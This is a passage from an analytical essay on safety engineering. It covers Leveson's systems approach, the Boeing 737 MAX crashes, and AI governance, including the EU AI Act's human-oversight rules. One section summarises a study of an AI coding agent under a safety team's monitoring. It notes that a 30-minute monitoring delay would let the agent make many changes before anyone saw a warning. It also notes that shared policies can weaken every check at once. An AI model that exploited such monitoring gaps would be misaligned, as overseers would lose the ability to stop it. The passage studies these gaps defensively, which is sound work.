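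This is a real advantage, but the evidence for it comes from one accident whose causes the analysts already knew, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have noticed the missing regulator beforehand. Leveson reports that her methods have proved more effective and cheaper than older ones, but she invented them. A better test would give several teams the same new design, have each use a different method, and compare their predictions with what later goes wrong.

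### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Indonesia's accident investigators, an international panel of aviation authorities and a US House committee each published a report on what went wrong.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wings meet the air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could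 act again five seconds later. They had to cut power to the tail's motor to stop it completely.

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. In March 2016 the company asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but according to the House committee, the officials who approved the request didn't know about the extension.

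The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would respond within about four seconds. From 2017 it knew that the warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the aircraft, but it didn't tell the FAA or airlines until after the first crash.

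Before that crash, awareness, responsibility and power were divided like this:

| Layer | Awareness | Responsibility, as a duty | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | One sensor reading, with no check on whether it was true | None, because software has no duties | Could push the nose down repeatedly |
| Pilots | Could feel the nose dropping, but hadn't been told that MCAS existed | To fly safely | Could cut the motor's power, if they recognised the problem in time |
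| Airlines | Hadn't been told about MCAS either | To train pilots and maintain aircraft | Could arrange training and keep an aircraft on the ground |
| Boeing | Knew how MCAS worked and how slowly a pilot might respond, though not everyone there knew both | To design a safe aircraft and inform the FAA and airlines | Could redesign MCAS and explain it to pilots |
| FAA | Parts of it knew about MCAS, but key officials didn't know about the extension | To certify the aircraft and approve the training | Could refuse certification, require training or ground the fleet |

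The pilots had the most immediate duty but little of the awareness they needed. Boeing had much more awareness and power. The FAA also had great power, but it depended on Boeing for information and had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf.

Information also failed to pass from one crew to the next. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They landed safely after cutting the power to the motor, but didn't record this step, so the next crew had to work out the problem for themselves.

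Within two weeks of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond to the fault, and Boeing had named MCAS, so the Ethiopian pilots had information that the Lion Air pilots had lacked. They cut the electricity to the tail's motor but couldn't move the tail back by hand. The flight data indicate that they then restored the electricity, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. This information had raised the pilots' awareness without giving them enough power to deal with the fault.

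The FAA also had information about the risk by December 2018, when it estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after a second crash, 135 days after the first crash had occurred.

The international panel found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it sent the FAA. This supports having a single person in charge, since it suggests that nobody had put all the information together. But each flight already had a captain in charge, and giving captains more responsibility wouldn't have helped them. It would have been better to make one engineer responsible for understanding MCAS as a whole, with the authority to delay certification until the FAA and the pilots understood it too.

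The MAX also weakens part of Leveson's case. She wrote in 2011 that manufacturers should play the main role in aircraft safety because they control the design directly, with the FAA overseeing them. That is sensible when a manufacturer reports its problems, but the regulator needs some way to find them itself when the manufacturer doesn't.

This division also left no one who clearly answered for the deaths. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

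### AI companies and regulators as controllers

Several researchers now apply Leveson's approach to AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), for example, models the governance of public algorithms as a hierarchy of control loops. In a simple version for a commercial AI system, the main controllers are the developer that trains a model, the business that deploys it and the regulator:

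| Controller | How it learns what is happening | What it can change | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests and records of use | The model, its safeguards and who may use it | Knowledge of how each customer uses the model |
| Deployer | Logs and complaints from staff or customers | Which tasks the system does, and whether to switch it off | Knowledge of how the developer trained the model |
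| Regulator | Company reports and inspections | Rules, penalties and permission to sell | Enough experts, and time to act before the technology changes |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a generic AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The engineers and the agent change the company's software, and a safety team oversees both.

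One hazard is that the company's safeguards no longer match what its model can do. Using STPA, Carlucci and colleagues find that the safety team might stop the agent too late, either because a warning is waiting in a queue or because the company's decision procedure takes too long. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough. An agent making one change a minute could make 30 changes before anyone saw the first warning.

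They also searched companies' published safety frameworks, along with related laws, for control actions that had no named owner. They found four:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting the system
- reporting incidents

The documents named someone who could expand a model's use but nobody who could reduce it. A company may well have assigned these duties internally, but an outsider can't check that from the public record.

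Carlucci and colleagues warn that the same policies can govern the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring, so relaxing those policies can weaken every check at once. Suppose three independent checks each miss one problem in ten, so that together they miss one in 1,000. If each check becomes three times as likely to miss a problem, together they miss 27 in 1,000. Dividing responsibility among several teams therefore protects less than it seems to if they all respond to the same pressure to work faster.

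Their study can't show how often any of this happens. They worked from public documents and accept that other analysts might have drawn a different structure. They say that testing the model alone wouldn't have produced their findings, which is plausible because a test of a model can't reveal who is allowed to switch it off. But they didn't run an older hazard analysis for comparison. *Unsafe at any AUC* leaves open whether the approach will be as useful for AI as for other technologies.

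### Control and oversight

The FAA's oversight identified a serious danger in December 2018, but the agency didn't exercise control by grounding the aircraft. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes the two. Control consists of operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews what has happened or works through policy and management, and it can detect a failure, help repair the damage or give people a reason to be more careful.

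Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. An auditor who discovers that a system is dangerous, but can't get anyone to stop it, has awareness without power. Oversight after the event may be enough when the harm is reversible, as when a bank refunds a fraudulent payment, but it isn't enough for irreversible harm such as deaths in a plane crash.

Whether someone's work counts as control or oversight can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. If an inspector removes faulty products at the end of a production line, a manager can count her as part of the line's control or as separate oversight of it. Manheim and Homewood accept this, but want organisations to write down which arrangement they are using, which risks it addresses, what it assumes and how it could fail.

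Those assumptions need rechecking when a system's use changes. For example, a self-driving car may rely on an adult passenger to take over in heavy rain. If a family starts sending its children to school alone in the car, that safeguard disappears even though nobody has changed the software.

### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits and override or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

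The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Competence, training and authority correspond closely to Flemisch's rule, but it is doubtful whether naming someone who has them is enough. Manheim and Homewood complain that the act assumes oversight will be effective without giving evidence or clearly defining what oversight requires, and leaves much of this to standards bodies. They cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell".

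Suppose a bank's software decides 3,000 loan applications a day, and the bank names an experienced loan officer to oversee it. She is properly trained and can overturn any decision. But if she checks every application in an eight-hour day, she has less than ten seconds for each, hardly more than the clerk who confirmed disconnections for an electricity company. The bank could argue that it has complied, and a regulator could reply that it hasn't given her the necessary support.

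The bank would do better to divide the work. The software could send her the 60 most doubtful or disputed applications, which would give her eight minutes for each. A colleague could compare results across groups of applicants every month, with the authority to suspend the software if it treated any group unfairly. Neither could correct a fault in how the developer had trained the software, so they would also need a way to report it, and the developer would need to have a duty to respond.
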